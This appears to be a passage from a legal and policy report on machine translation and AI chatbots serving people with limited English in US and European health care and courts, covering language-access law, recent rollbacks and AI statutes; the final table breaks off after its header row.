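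Johana Bhuiyan's *Lost in AI translation* (2023) describes a Spanish speaker who had colloquially called her abusive father *mi jefe*, which the translation rendered literally as "my boss". These reports come largely from translators and advocates who help asylum seekers and see the cases that went wrong. They show that such errors happen and can be serious, but not how common they are.

A machine translation can also fail a legal test even when the person appears to agree. In 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, and used Google Translate to ask to search his car. It produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which can mean "Can I look for the car?" The trooper took his response as consent and found methamphetamine and cocaine.

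In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal district court in Kansas excluded the drugs from evidence because the government had not shown that the driver gave clear and specific consent, freely and with an understanding of what he was agreeing to. The court also rejected the prosecution's argument that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, since he could have used a more reliable way of communicating.

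The decision was based on the facts of one roadside conversation and did not forbid police to use translation software. It matters to deployers because the language was Spanish, in which Google Translate scores best. A tool that is right nine times out of ten can still be a poor basis for a decision that depends on one sentence, particularly when the person being questioned can't tell what the officer meant to ask.

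Ireland's Courts Service spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting and is considering AI translators to save money, according to Murphy (2026), in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*. A court that used AI translators would need to know how often they confuse pronouns and dates, which the hospital studies do not measure separately.

### What people get without the machine

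Professional translations and interpreters often don't reach the patients who need them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language got discharge instructions in that language. According to Imperial College London, hospitals in London often give families this information in English or through unchecked, informal translation. Martos and colleagues note that a professional translation usually takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. A good machine draft could shorten that wait, even where the rules require a person to review it.

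In an interview with Kurtzman, Khoong called Google Translate "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". This is persuasive for Spanish speakers, since a machine can produce in seconds something close to what a professional would deliver next week. It is less persuasive for the Somali families in the Seattle study. A mother who can't read an English sheet knows she needs help, but if she receives a wrong Somali version with no sign of error, she may simply follow it.

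Hospitals also have alternatives to giving patients a bad translation or none. Taira and colleagues point out that most American hospitals can reach a telephone interpreter even when they can't get a text translated quickly. They recommend giving the patient the English sheet, having the interpreter go through it aloud, and asking the patient to explain it back. For languages that machines translate badly, it is therefore often fairer to compare machine translation with a telephone interpreter than with no translation.

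Comparing apps with ad hoc interpreters is harder. The recordings by Flores and colleagues showed that untrained interpreters make many consequential mistakes. But Flores and colleagues counted individual errors, while Feinberg and colleagues counted passages that contained at least one, so their figures can't be used to judge whether an app is safer than a bilingual relative. A useful trial would give the same conversations to an app, a trained interpreter and a bilingual relative, and it would be cheap to run.

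Slator also describes a 2020 review that found no documented case in which machine translation had caused bad medical advice or another serious problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hospital would rarely discover such a case. If a patient keeps taking her kidney medicine because of a mistranslated instruction and returns a week later in worse condition, her record will show the illness but probably not the mistranslation. Khoong and colleagues recommend printing the English beside the translation, which would at least let a pharmacist or an English-speaking relative notice the mistake.

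## What does language-access law require?

In the United States, a clinic's duty to serve patients in their own language comes from a ban on national-origin discrimination, not from a general language-access law. Courts and agencies extended the ban to cover language, but since 2025 the federal government has undone part of that extension. The rule that matters most to the clinic network, a 2024 health care regulation, remains in force and explicitly covers machine translation.

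### From national origin to language

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, but it does not mention language. Most hospitals and clinics receive federal money, many of them through Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

The Supreme Court linked language to national-origin discrimination in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco's public schools had 2,856 pupils of Chinese ancestry who did not speak English, and about 1,800 of them got no extra help learning it. The Court held that giving these children the same teachers and textbooks as everyone else was not equal treatment, because they couldn't follow the lessons. It relied on a Title VI regulation that bars methods of running a programme that have the effect of discriminating by national origin, even unintentionally.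 Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact.

Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but wrote that numbers were "at the heart of this case". He did not think the ruling settled what a school owed a single child who spoke only German or Polish. The clinic's few Yoruba speakers are in much the same position.

Courts have not always treated language as a stand-in for national origin. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to Social Security notices printed only in English. It reasoned that the government had distinguished people by whether they knew English, not by nationality.

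*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) then limited who could enforce the rule against discriminatory effects. Alabama offered its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, because the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination and the regulations went further. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, so federal agencies could still enforce them.

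After *Sandoval*, our patient could sue a clinic that turned her away because of where she came from. But if the clinic just had no one who spoke Yoruba, her main remedy under Title VI was to complain to the federal government. The Department of Justice (2025) describes its own enforcement since 2001 of the disparate-impact rules that cover such cases as "minimal and sporadic". It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when it made thousands of funding awards a year.

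Patients who can sue may still recover little. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), a deaf patient sued a physiotherapy provider that had refused her a sign-language interpreter. The Supreme Court held that she could not recover damages for emotional distress under the anti-discrimination laws that apply to recipients of federal money.

### Four factors for "reasonable steps"

The statute and case law did not set out what a clinic should do day to day, so agencies supplied the detail. In 2000, President Clinton instructed federal agencies, through Executive Order 13166, to write guidance for the organisations they funded. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told recipients to take "reasonable steps" to give people with limited English proficiency (LEP) meaningful access. What is reasonable depends on four factors: how many people with LEP the programme may serve, how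 often they use it, how important the service is, and the organisation's resources relative to the cost.

Suppose the clinic network has 40,000 patients, including 6,000 Spanish speakers and 80 Yoruba speakers with LEP, and professionally translating a leaflet costs $200.

| Factor | Spanish | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6,000 patients, or 15% | 80 patients, or 0.2% |
| Frequency | Dozens of contacts a day | A few contacts a week |
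| Importance | High for medicines, low for parking | High for medicines, low for parking |
| Cost of one translated leaflet | 3 cents per patient | $2.50 per patient |

Numbers, frequency and cost all favour doing more in Spanish, so the clinic could reasonably employ Spanish interpreters and translate its leaflets into Spanish, while relying on a telephone service for Yoruba. But importance does not depend on the language, since stopping tuberculosis treatment after two months is as dangerous for a Yoruba speaker as for anyone else. The clinic might be excused for not having a parking map in Yoruba because few patients speak it, but that would be a poor reason to leave her question about the tablets unanswered.

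Cost is also a weak excuse when interpreting by telephone is adequate. The San Francisco hospital that put interpreter telephones at every bedside paid $28,001 for eight months of calls, or just under $10 a call at 7.9 calls for each of 365 discharges. Prices have changed since 2009, and a rare language may cost more, but a clinic with a few Yoruba conversations a week could probably afford the calls.

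The HHS guidance also contains a "safe harbor" for written translation, a level of service that counts as strong evidence of compliance. An organisation reaches it by translating its vital documents for every language group that includes at least 5% of the people it may serve or 1,000 people, whichever is smaller. For 40,000 patients the threshold is 1,000, so the network would translate its consent forms into Spanish but not Yoruba. The safe harbor covers only documents, so a group below the threshold may still need interpreters.

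The test is flexible, and HHS says a step may be reasonable for a large provider and unreasonable for a small one. But its outcome is hard to predict because nothing fixes how much weight each factor gets. Frequency also depends partly on how well the clinic serves speakers of a language. If it serves Yoruba speakers badly, few will come, and it could then cite their low numbers as a reason not to improve. The guidance reduces this problem by counting everyone eligible for the service, including people who never come.

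### The health rule and "each individual"

Health care has a stricter rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, applies the Title VI ban to health programmes and also bans discrimination by sex, age and disability. Youdelman and de Kervor note that it also covers programmes that Title VI does not, including those the federal government runs and the marketplaces where people buy insurance.

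The current regulation dates from 2024. Its main language provisions are in 45 CFR 92.201, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR). Health organisations must do what is reasonable to make their services meaningfully accessible to "each individual" with limited English whom they may serve or directly affect, including companions such as the mother of a sick child.

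The words "each individual" matter to the Yoruba speaker because the 2020 version of the rule used the four factors, which included the size of her language group. Under the 2024 version, HHS must give "substantial weight" to the importance of the service and of the particular communication, and then consider other relevant factors, such as how well the clinic's written procedures work. The text no longer lists the number of speakers or the cost. A clinic could still argue that a very expensive step was not reasonable, but it would have a harder time justifying less help on the grounds that she was one of only 80 speakers.

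Language help must be free, "accurate and timely", and must protect the patient's privacy and her freedom to decide. The clinic has to offer a qualified interpreter when she needs one and use a qualified translator for any document that needs translating. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health organisations, explains that an employee's own claim to speak the language isn't enough to prove proficiency. It also advises clinics to find someone else if the interpreter and the patient know each other. That advice is sensible for privacy but could be hard to follow in a small Yoruba community, where a remote interpreter from another city may be the easiest solution.

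The clinic may not make a patient bring or pay for her own interpreter, and she may refuse language assistance. An unqualified adult may interpret temporarily in an emergency. Otherwise, an unqualified adult companion may interpret only if the patient asks for this in private, with a qualified interpreter present to confirm the request. A child may interpret only in an emergency. These limits fit what Flores and colleagues found about untrained interpreters.

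Health organisations must also publish a notice that language help is available and free, in English and at least the 15 languages that people with LEP speak most in the state. The clinic has to send the notice every year, display it on its website and premises, and attach it to documents such as consent forms and discharge papers. If Yoruba ranks sixteenth in the state, our patient has the same right to an interpreter as a Spanish speaker, but the notice may not be available in her language.

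### When a person must check the machine

The rule permits machine translation, but it requires a qualified human translator to review the result in any of three situations:

- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with LEP
- "accuracy is essential"
- the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

A leaflet on tuberculosis tablets would meet all three conditions. "Hold the kidney medicine", the instruction that Google Translate reversed, contains no difficult words, but it is non-literal and accuracy is essential. Even an appointment reminder probably qualifies, since the date has to be right. A clinic that follows the wording closely will have to check almost all the medical text it machine-translates, but not a notice about a new car park.

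The HHS letter says that when a text needs no review, patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors. The regulation does not require this warning, and the letter states that it does not bind the public. The letter also describes an exception for emergencies. A paramedic with no other way to communicate may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, provided a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable.

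The regulation does not define "reviewed." It sets no error rate and does not require the reviewer to compare the translation with the original line by line. This could matter a great deal with modern systems, because someone who reads only the Yoruba might approve a mistranslation such as "keep taking the kidney medicine" because it reads clearly and naturally. The separate requirement that services be accurate should rule out such a light check, but a more explicit rule would be better.

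If a patient goes home before a reviewer is available, the clinic could explain the English sheet through a telephone interpreter, as Taira and colleagues recommend, and send the checked translation later.

It is less clear whether the review rule covers speech. The HHS letter defines machine translation as text-based, whereas Youdelman and de Kervor say that it includes spoken output. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a live consultation. If the rule doesn't cover speech, the clinic must still offer a qualified interpreter. If it does, a translator would have to check each sentence before the patient acted on it, and a clinic that can arrange that might as well use an interpreter. Neither definition settles what the law requires when a chatbot composes its own answer in Yoruba.

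### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the official language of the United States and revoked Executive Order 13166. Several agencies then withdrew guidance or repealed rules, with these results for the clinic network:

| Source of the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Title VI, the statute | Unchanged |
| HHS rules against disparate impact under Title VI | Repealed in July 2026 |
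| Executive Order 13166 | Revoked in March 2025 |
| Guidance from Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security | Withdrawn |
| Section 1557, the statute | Unchanged |
| Language provisions of the 2024 health rule | In force |

The order applies to federal agencies and does not require them to stop offering services in other languages. A Justice Department memorandum of July 2025 went further and suggested that agencies consider working only in English, according to *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, a post by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. The department also withdrew its guidance to the organisations it funds and closed LEP.gov, a website with practical advice on interpreters and translation contracts.

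Other departments followed. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections* reports that the Treasury has rescinded its 2005 guidance and expects to issue a new version. AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) records that Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance on 14 July 2026. A blog post by the translation company Dynamic Language, *DHS Rescinded Its Title VI Language Access Guidance*, quotes the notice as saying that recipients "have a continuing obligation to comply with Title VI". Recipients now have less official advice on how to comply.

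The repeal of the disparate-impact rules changed the law itself. The Department of Justice repealed its rules in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June 2026. The Labor Department's repeal took effect in early July, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026), and the Department of Education (2026) followed on 24 July. HHS announced its repeal on 23 July.

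The provisions that HHS removed from its Title VI regulations include the ban on methods of administration with a discriminatory effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The Supreme Court relied on that ban in *Lau*, and HHS cited it as legal authority for its four-factor guidance. A summary of the guidance was still on the department's website in late July 2026, after the ban had been removed. The four factors remain a useful way to plan a service, but a clinic can no longer assume that HHS would enforce them under Title VI.

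The Department of Justice gave two main reasons for its repeal. It argued that an agency carrying out a ban on intentional discrimination has no power to forbid unintentional effects. It also argued that organisations afraid of liability for unequal outcomes would start making decisions based on race to even out those outcomes.

The worry about race has little force for interpreter services, because a clinic learns who needs an interpreter by asking which language each patient prefers, and it can telephone a Yoruba interpreter without recording anyone's race. The argument about the agency's powers is harder to answer, since the Court said in *Sandoval* that the regulations forbade conduct that the statute permits. But it left the regulations standing. LanguageLine, a company that sells interpreting, stresses in *DOJ Scales Back Title VI Civil Rights Protections* that neither Congress nor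 the Court forced the department to repeal them. The Milbank Memorial Fund's opinion piece *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* calls the department's account "a gross misrepresentation of the law".

Title VI complaints about language now depend on what counts as intentional discrimination. LanguageLine, citing the Justice Department's legal manual, argues that it includes knowingly harming people because of their national origin, and that failing to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access is one example. The Supreme Court applies a stricter test in constitutional cases. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), an official must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply that test, a clinic that knows its Yoruba service is bad and leaves it that way to save money has probably not discriminated intentionally.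 Its records could still be used against it, since HHS says it will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent.

The health rule therefore matters more than it did. LeadingAge states that the July repeal affects only Title VI. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on national origin.

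The rule may be less secure than this suggests. Section 1557 borrows its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a clinic under investigation could argue that a duty to provide interpreters also goes beyond the statute. HHS could reply that Congress wrote a separate law for health care and told the department to make rules under it. The National Health Law Program is reassured that an agency must normally consult the public before changing a regulation. But HHS repealed its Title VI provisions without consulting it, and the Justice Department had justified skipping the same step by citing an exception for rules about grants and benefits.

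Clinics also have reasons to comply apart from federal enforcement. Youdelman and de Kervor mention a study that identified 35 malpractice and negligence cases linked to poor language access, and patients can bring such cases under state law whatever happens to Title VI.

### Interpreters in criminal courts

In criminal cases, the right to an interpreter rests on the fairness of the trial, so a defendant need not prove discrimination. In *United States ex rel. Negron v. New York* (1970), a federal appeals court held that the state had denied a fair trial to Rogelio Negron, a Spanish speaker who knew no English and was convicted of murder. His lawyer knew no Spanish. Twelve of the 14 prosecution witnesses testified in English, and Negron got only brief summaries from the prosecution's interpreter during breaks. The court wrote that most of the trial must have been "a babble of voices" to him.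 It held that the trial judge should have told him he had a right to an interpreter, at public expense if he could not pay.

The Court Interpreters Act of 1978 covers federal court cases that the United States government brings. The judge must use a certified interpreter or, if none is reasonably available, someone otherwise qualified. The federal certification exam currently exists only for Spanish, so if a defendant speaks Yoruba, the court would have to establish the interpreter's ability in another way. A defendant can give up the right to an interpreter only after the judge has explained that right through an interpreter and approved the decision.

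Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone charged with a crime "the free assistance of an interpreter" if they cannot understand or speak the language of the court. In *Luedicke, Belkacem and Koç v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not bill a defendant for the interpreter, even after convicting him. In *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), it added that, besides appointing an interpreter, authorities may have to check that the interpreting is adequate if they have notice of a problem.

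The European Union's Directive 2010/64/EU requires interpreting in criminal proceedings to be good enough "to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings", so that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves. The right to interpreting begins with police questioning. Suspects must also get written translations of essential documents, including the charge and the judgment, and must be able to complain if the quality is too low. The directive applies in Ireland, so a criminal court there that adopted AI translators, as the Courts Service is considering, would still have to meet its standard.

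In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Hungarian police had questioned a Swedish citizen through an interpreter. The trial judge could not find out how the interpreter had been selected or whether the interpreter and the accused had understood each other. The Court of Justice held that a state may not try someone in their absence if poor interpreting kept them from learning what they were accused of, or if nobody can establish how good the interpreting was.

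### A health system outside the United States

England has no equivalent of 45 CFR 92.201. The Equality Act 2010 does not list language as a protected characteristic, but its definition of race includes nationality and national origins. A clinic's English-only policy could therefore be indirect discrimination, which means a rule that applies to everyone but puts people of some origins at a particular disadvantage. The clinic has a defence if the policy is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The English test is based on a policy's effects, like the one American agencies have just abandoned under Title VI. A patient can take such a claim to court herself.

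The practical detail comes from guidance. In 2018, NHS England, which oversees the public health service, published principles for interpreting in primary care that resemble the American rule. Interpreting should be free to patients, professionals should provide it, and family members should not normally take their place. NHS England advised against automated online translation because nobody could assure its quality. A better model would not meet that objection unless someone had also tested it so that the clinic could vouch for it.

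Many of these rules, but not all, make interpreting free. In 2018, Denmark began charging most patients who needed an interpreter after living in the country for more than three years. Supporters saw the charge as an incentive to learn Danish. The objection is that patients may instead bring a relative or stay at home, and that any resulting misunderstanding affects both patient and doctor.

### What the rules have in common

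With exceptions like the Danish charge, these rules place the burden of a language barrier on the organisation. It has to find and pay for an interpreter and is responsible for the quality of the interpreting, because the patient or defendant is badly placed to do any of this. For the same reason, an employee's own claim to speak fluent Yoruba is not enough under the American health rule, and European courts consider whether anyone could check the interpreting.

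The rules are also stricter when a mistranslation could do more harm. Machine translation may be used without human review for a parking notice but not for a consent form, and a defendant is entitled to a written translation of the charge but not of every page in the file. A patient may decline an interpreter and a defendant may sometimes waive one, but both should first understand what they are being offered.

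These rules differ most in how they treat small language groups. A criminal court may not deny a defendant an interpreter because his language is rare, and the 2024 health rule comes close to this by protecting each individual. The four-factor guidance and the list of 15 languages give more to larger groups. A clinic can more easily defend that difference for leaflets, which cost less per reader when more people read them, than for a phone call about one patient's tablets.

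Meaningful access and a fair trial are both minimum standards. A Yoruba speaker who gets a correct but brief answer about her treatment may have had meaningful access, even if an English speaker with the same question got a fuller, clearer one.

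## Does existing law bind AI deployers?

Congress and federal agencies wrote most language-access rules with interpreters and documents in mind. An organisation's funding and what its chatbot does determine whether these rules bind it. Newer AI laws fill few of the gaps because most of them cover automated decisions about people, which don't include a chatbot's wrong answer to a question about tuberculosis tablets.

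### Who falls under the federal rules

The 2024 health rule applies to any health programme that receives money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), directly or indirectly. If an organisation's main business is health care or health insurance, the rule applies to everything it does (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The clinic network therefore can't treat its chatbot as a separate, unregulated service. An insurer that takes federal subsidies for some of its plans must follow the rule for its other plans too.

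Buying the chatbot from a supplier doesn't remove the duty. HHS wrote in its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) that a hospital may not discriminate in billing through a contractor, and the same reasoning fits a chatbot. Moving the chatbot into a subsidiary might not remove the duty either. HHS would consider how far the two companies share owners and managers, and whether they separated to avoid civil rights law.

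A state Medicaid programme also falls under the health rule. A housing office or unemployment agency that gets its federal money from another department usually falls only under Title VI, the ban on national-origin discrimination. If that department has repealed its disparate-impact rules, the agency mainly has to avoid intentional discrimination.

Neither law covers a company that sells a health app to the public and takes no federal money. Selling software to the government doesn't change this, because the health rule excludes ordinary procurement contracts from its definition of federal assistance. Our patient therefore has a federal right to language help when she writes to the clinic, but not when she asks a consumer chatbot the same question at home.

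Even the ban on intentional discrimination could apply if the clinic saved money by running a strong model in English and a weak one in Yoruba. The health rule defines national origin to include the "linguistic characteristics" of a group. National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) lists giving some people a service that is "different or provided differently" among the forms of discrimination that federal rules prohibit. The clinic could reply that it chose the weak model for its price, not because of who would use it. That defence might succeed, but the clinic would be legally safer if it had not chosen models by language.

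### Translation or composition?

Under the health rule, a qualified human translator must check a machine translation when the text is important or difficult. The rule refers to the "underlying text" and to "source documents or materials". A clinic that machine-translates a leaflet about tuberculosis tablets clearly has both. But when a patient asks in Yoruba whether she may stop taking the tablets, and a chatbot writes its answer in Yoruba, there may be no original to translate.

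The rule's wording favours a narrow reading that excludes such answers, because it defines machine translation as producing "instant translations between various languages", and a Yoruba answer to a Yoruba question involves only one. The rule's history also supports this reading. An earlier HHS statement quoted by Slator concerned "translating written documents", and one comment on the 2024 rule described a state health department's website that had turned "the vaccine is not required" into the Spanish for "the vaccine is not necessary". In practice, no translator checks what a bilingual nurse tells a patient in Yoruba, and a live chatbot could hardly work if a translator had to approve every reply.

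The case for a broader reading is based on the rule's purpose. HHS required human review because the technology can make errors and communication in health care is critical, and both reasons apply to a chatbot. Under a narrow reading, a clinic could also avoid review by changing its instruction to the model from "translate this leaflet" to "explain this leaflet in Yoruba". When one commenter predicted products with too little human review, HHS replied that any new machine translation technology would have to include the review that the rule requires, but it was assuming that the product translates.

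How the system works could decide the matter:

| How the system produces a Yoruba answer | Is there an underlying text? | Does the review rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Translates an English answer that staff approved in advance | Yes | Yes, but one check covers every later use |
| Drafts a reply in English, then translates it | Yes, the draft | Probably, for each important reply |
| Composes in Yoruba from an English leaflet | Partly | Arguable |
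| Composes in Yoruba from what the model learned in training | No | Probably not |

This result is perverse because the last design gives staff the least control over what the patient reads, yet is the least likely to need review.

HHS has not settled whether its machine translation rule covers software that composes its own answers. Its published discussion of machine translation doesn't mention such software, though the department promised to revisit the rule as the technology develops. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, concludes that the federal framework "neither clearly encompasses nor excludes" AI translation. A new HHS letter might not settle the question, because under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous. The narrow reading, which excludes this software,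 seems better because the software composes answers without translating anything.

Even if the clinic won this argument, it would still have a general duty to provide meaningful access, which doesn't depend on translation. If it relies on the chatbot for language help, that help must be accurate; otherwise, it must provide other help, such as a qualified interpreter. It can't count the chatbot as bilingual staff, because the rule limits that category to members of its workforce who have demonstrated their proficiency. Winning would therefore let the clinic use the chatbot to answer in Yoruba without checking each reply first, but the clinic would remain responsible for wrong answers.

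### AI interpreters of speech

The letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights describes machine translation as text-based, but HHS had already written in the Federal Register that the definition covers speech as well as writing. The regulation mentions "an option for audio input or output". This wording fits an app that turns speech into text, translates the text and reads out the result. It fits less well with a model that converts speech in one language directly into speech in another, because such a model may not use text at any step.

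In both cases, the clinic must still offer a qualified interpreter. A supplier might argue that an accurate enough app counts as one, though the rule also expects interpreters to follow professional ethics. Nguyen thinks AI can assist with interpreting but can't replace a qualified human. A California bill, AB 1242, would explicitly exclude AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. It was pending in the state Senate in May 2026.

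A patient may turn down an interpreter and use the app instead, but HHS says a clinic may not coerce her into declining. A receptionist who hands her a tablet and mentions an interpreter only if she objects has not really offered one.

### Tools that support clinical decisions

A separate provision, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids organisations covered by the health rule from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. HHS gives flowcharts for rationing care in a crisis as an example and has confirmed that AI systems count. Since May 2025, organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

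HHS excluded patient scheduling unrelated to clinical decisions, so the provision doesn't cover moving an appointment from Thursday to the following week. The provision may well cover the advice about tablets, because HHS included tools that recommend care or provide "disease management guidance". The clinic could object that its chatbot informs the patient rather than a clinician making a decision. That objection is weaker if the chatbot also determines which messages about chest pain go straight to a nurse.

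The main weakness for language gaps is in the duty to look for risky tools. A risk score that uses the patient's preferred language might count as measuring national origin, but a chatbot that receives a message in Yoruba may have no such input. The clinic could search all its tools for suspect variables and never discover that Yoruba speakers get worse advice. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but it is uncertain whether an unintended gap would violate it now that HHS has abandoned disparate impact under Title VI.

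### Colorado's two laws

Colorado nearly had an AI law that addressed language directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on any of several traits, including "limited proficiency in the English language". Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of each system every year and list the metrics they used to judge its performance.

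Colorado's AI Act never took effect. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to intervene, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). A federal court blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April, before its planned start on 30 June, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

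The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. It covers AI that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, give people a way to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The bill mentions limited English proficiency only in a requirement to make notices reasonably accessible. Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations, which should include known gaps in performance between languages.

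Many chatbots fall outside the new law. It excludes a chatbot that provides information or answers questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. It also excludes routine scheduling and tools that a person uses only to translate or summarise information for administrative review.

Most of the law would not apply to the clinic network anyway, because health organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but the section requiring notices to be accessible to people with limited English proficiency doesn't apply to them. A Yoruba speaker's right to understand the notice would therefore have to come from the federal health rule.

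Many chatbot users lost little protection in the repeal, because the 2024 act also excluded many chatbots. The act covered a question-answering chatbot only if the chatbot lacked a policy against harmful and discriminatory content or was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as whether someone gets care. Advice about tablets would rarely be a substantial factor in such a decision. A Spanish speaker whom an AI system interviews for a loan lost more. But the word "unlawful" in the act left it unclear whether the act itself forbade treating her worse because of her English, or did so only where another law already applied.

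Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law's notice and review requirements, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the extra work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

### Language in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't require systems to be equally accurate in every language, but several of its duties for high-risk systems affect language performance:

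- Article 10 requires providers to use data that suits the people and the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" for which they intend the system. They must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
- Article 15 requires a level of accuracy appropriate to the system's purpose.
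- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.
- Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists language among the forbidden grounds of discrimination.

A German benefits agency might use AI to assess claims in German, Turkish and Arabic. If the provider intends the system for all three languages, the system's data should cover all three, and the instructions should probably warn the agency if accuracy is lower in Arabic. The provider could avoid this work by offering the system for German only. An agency that used it for Arabic claims anyway would breach its own duty to follow the instructions.

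The high-risk list includes AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, sorts emergency patients by urgency or assesses asylum claims. A chatbot that books appointments and answers general questions about medicines would probably not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device. The act's introductory text also gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that may be exempt from the high-risk category. That exemption is hard to defend for asylum claims, where one mistranslated pronoun can be decisive.

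*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

### California's rule for messages to patients

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law doesn't cover purely administrative messages, so a clinic's chatbot would have to show the notice when answering a patient's question about her tablets but not when moving her appointment.

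AB 3030 lets the clinic leave out the notice if a licensed health professional reads and reviews the message first. A doctor who can't read Yoruba can't properly review a Yoruba message. The law doesn't specify the language of the notice or require the clinic to disclose how accurate the chatbot is in Yoruba.

### Could a language gap make a product deceptive?

Consumer-protection law matters most for apps that fall outside the language-access rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

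Suppose an app maker's own tests show that its app gets 10% of medical questions wrong in English and 22% wrong in Yoruba. If the company advertises the app as equally accurate in both languages, the claim is false. If it calls the app "safe" in a Yoruba advertisement, a regulator would have to show that readers took this to mean something the test results contradict, which would not be difficult with more than one answer in five wrong. The case is weakest against a company that offers Yoruba as a language option but makes no promises about the app.

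In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC held that a company acted unfairly, but not deceptively, when it failed to warn farmers properly that its tractors could spray hot fuel. Selling a product implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose, and the accidents were too rare to make that claim false. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A Yoruba speaker who never sees the English answer has little chance of avoiding injury from a less reliable Yoruba one. The app maker could argue that imperfect answers in Yoruba still help more people than they harm.

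A company that never tests has no bad results to hide, but it may still violate such a law through the claims it makes. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the slogan "accurate in 50 languages" would be risky for a company that had tested only five.

Several state attorneys general have already used the deception theory to sue OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The allegations remain unproven, and the suits don't concern language gaps. A case about a chatbot's reliability in Yoruba would follow the same reasoning, with test results by language as the evidence.

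The deception theory has limits for the clinic network. The FTC generally has no authority over non-profit organisations, which include many American hospitals, and state laws vary. A company can also avoid a deception claim by promising less, without improving its product.

### Who must do what

| Deployer | What it must do | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
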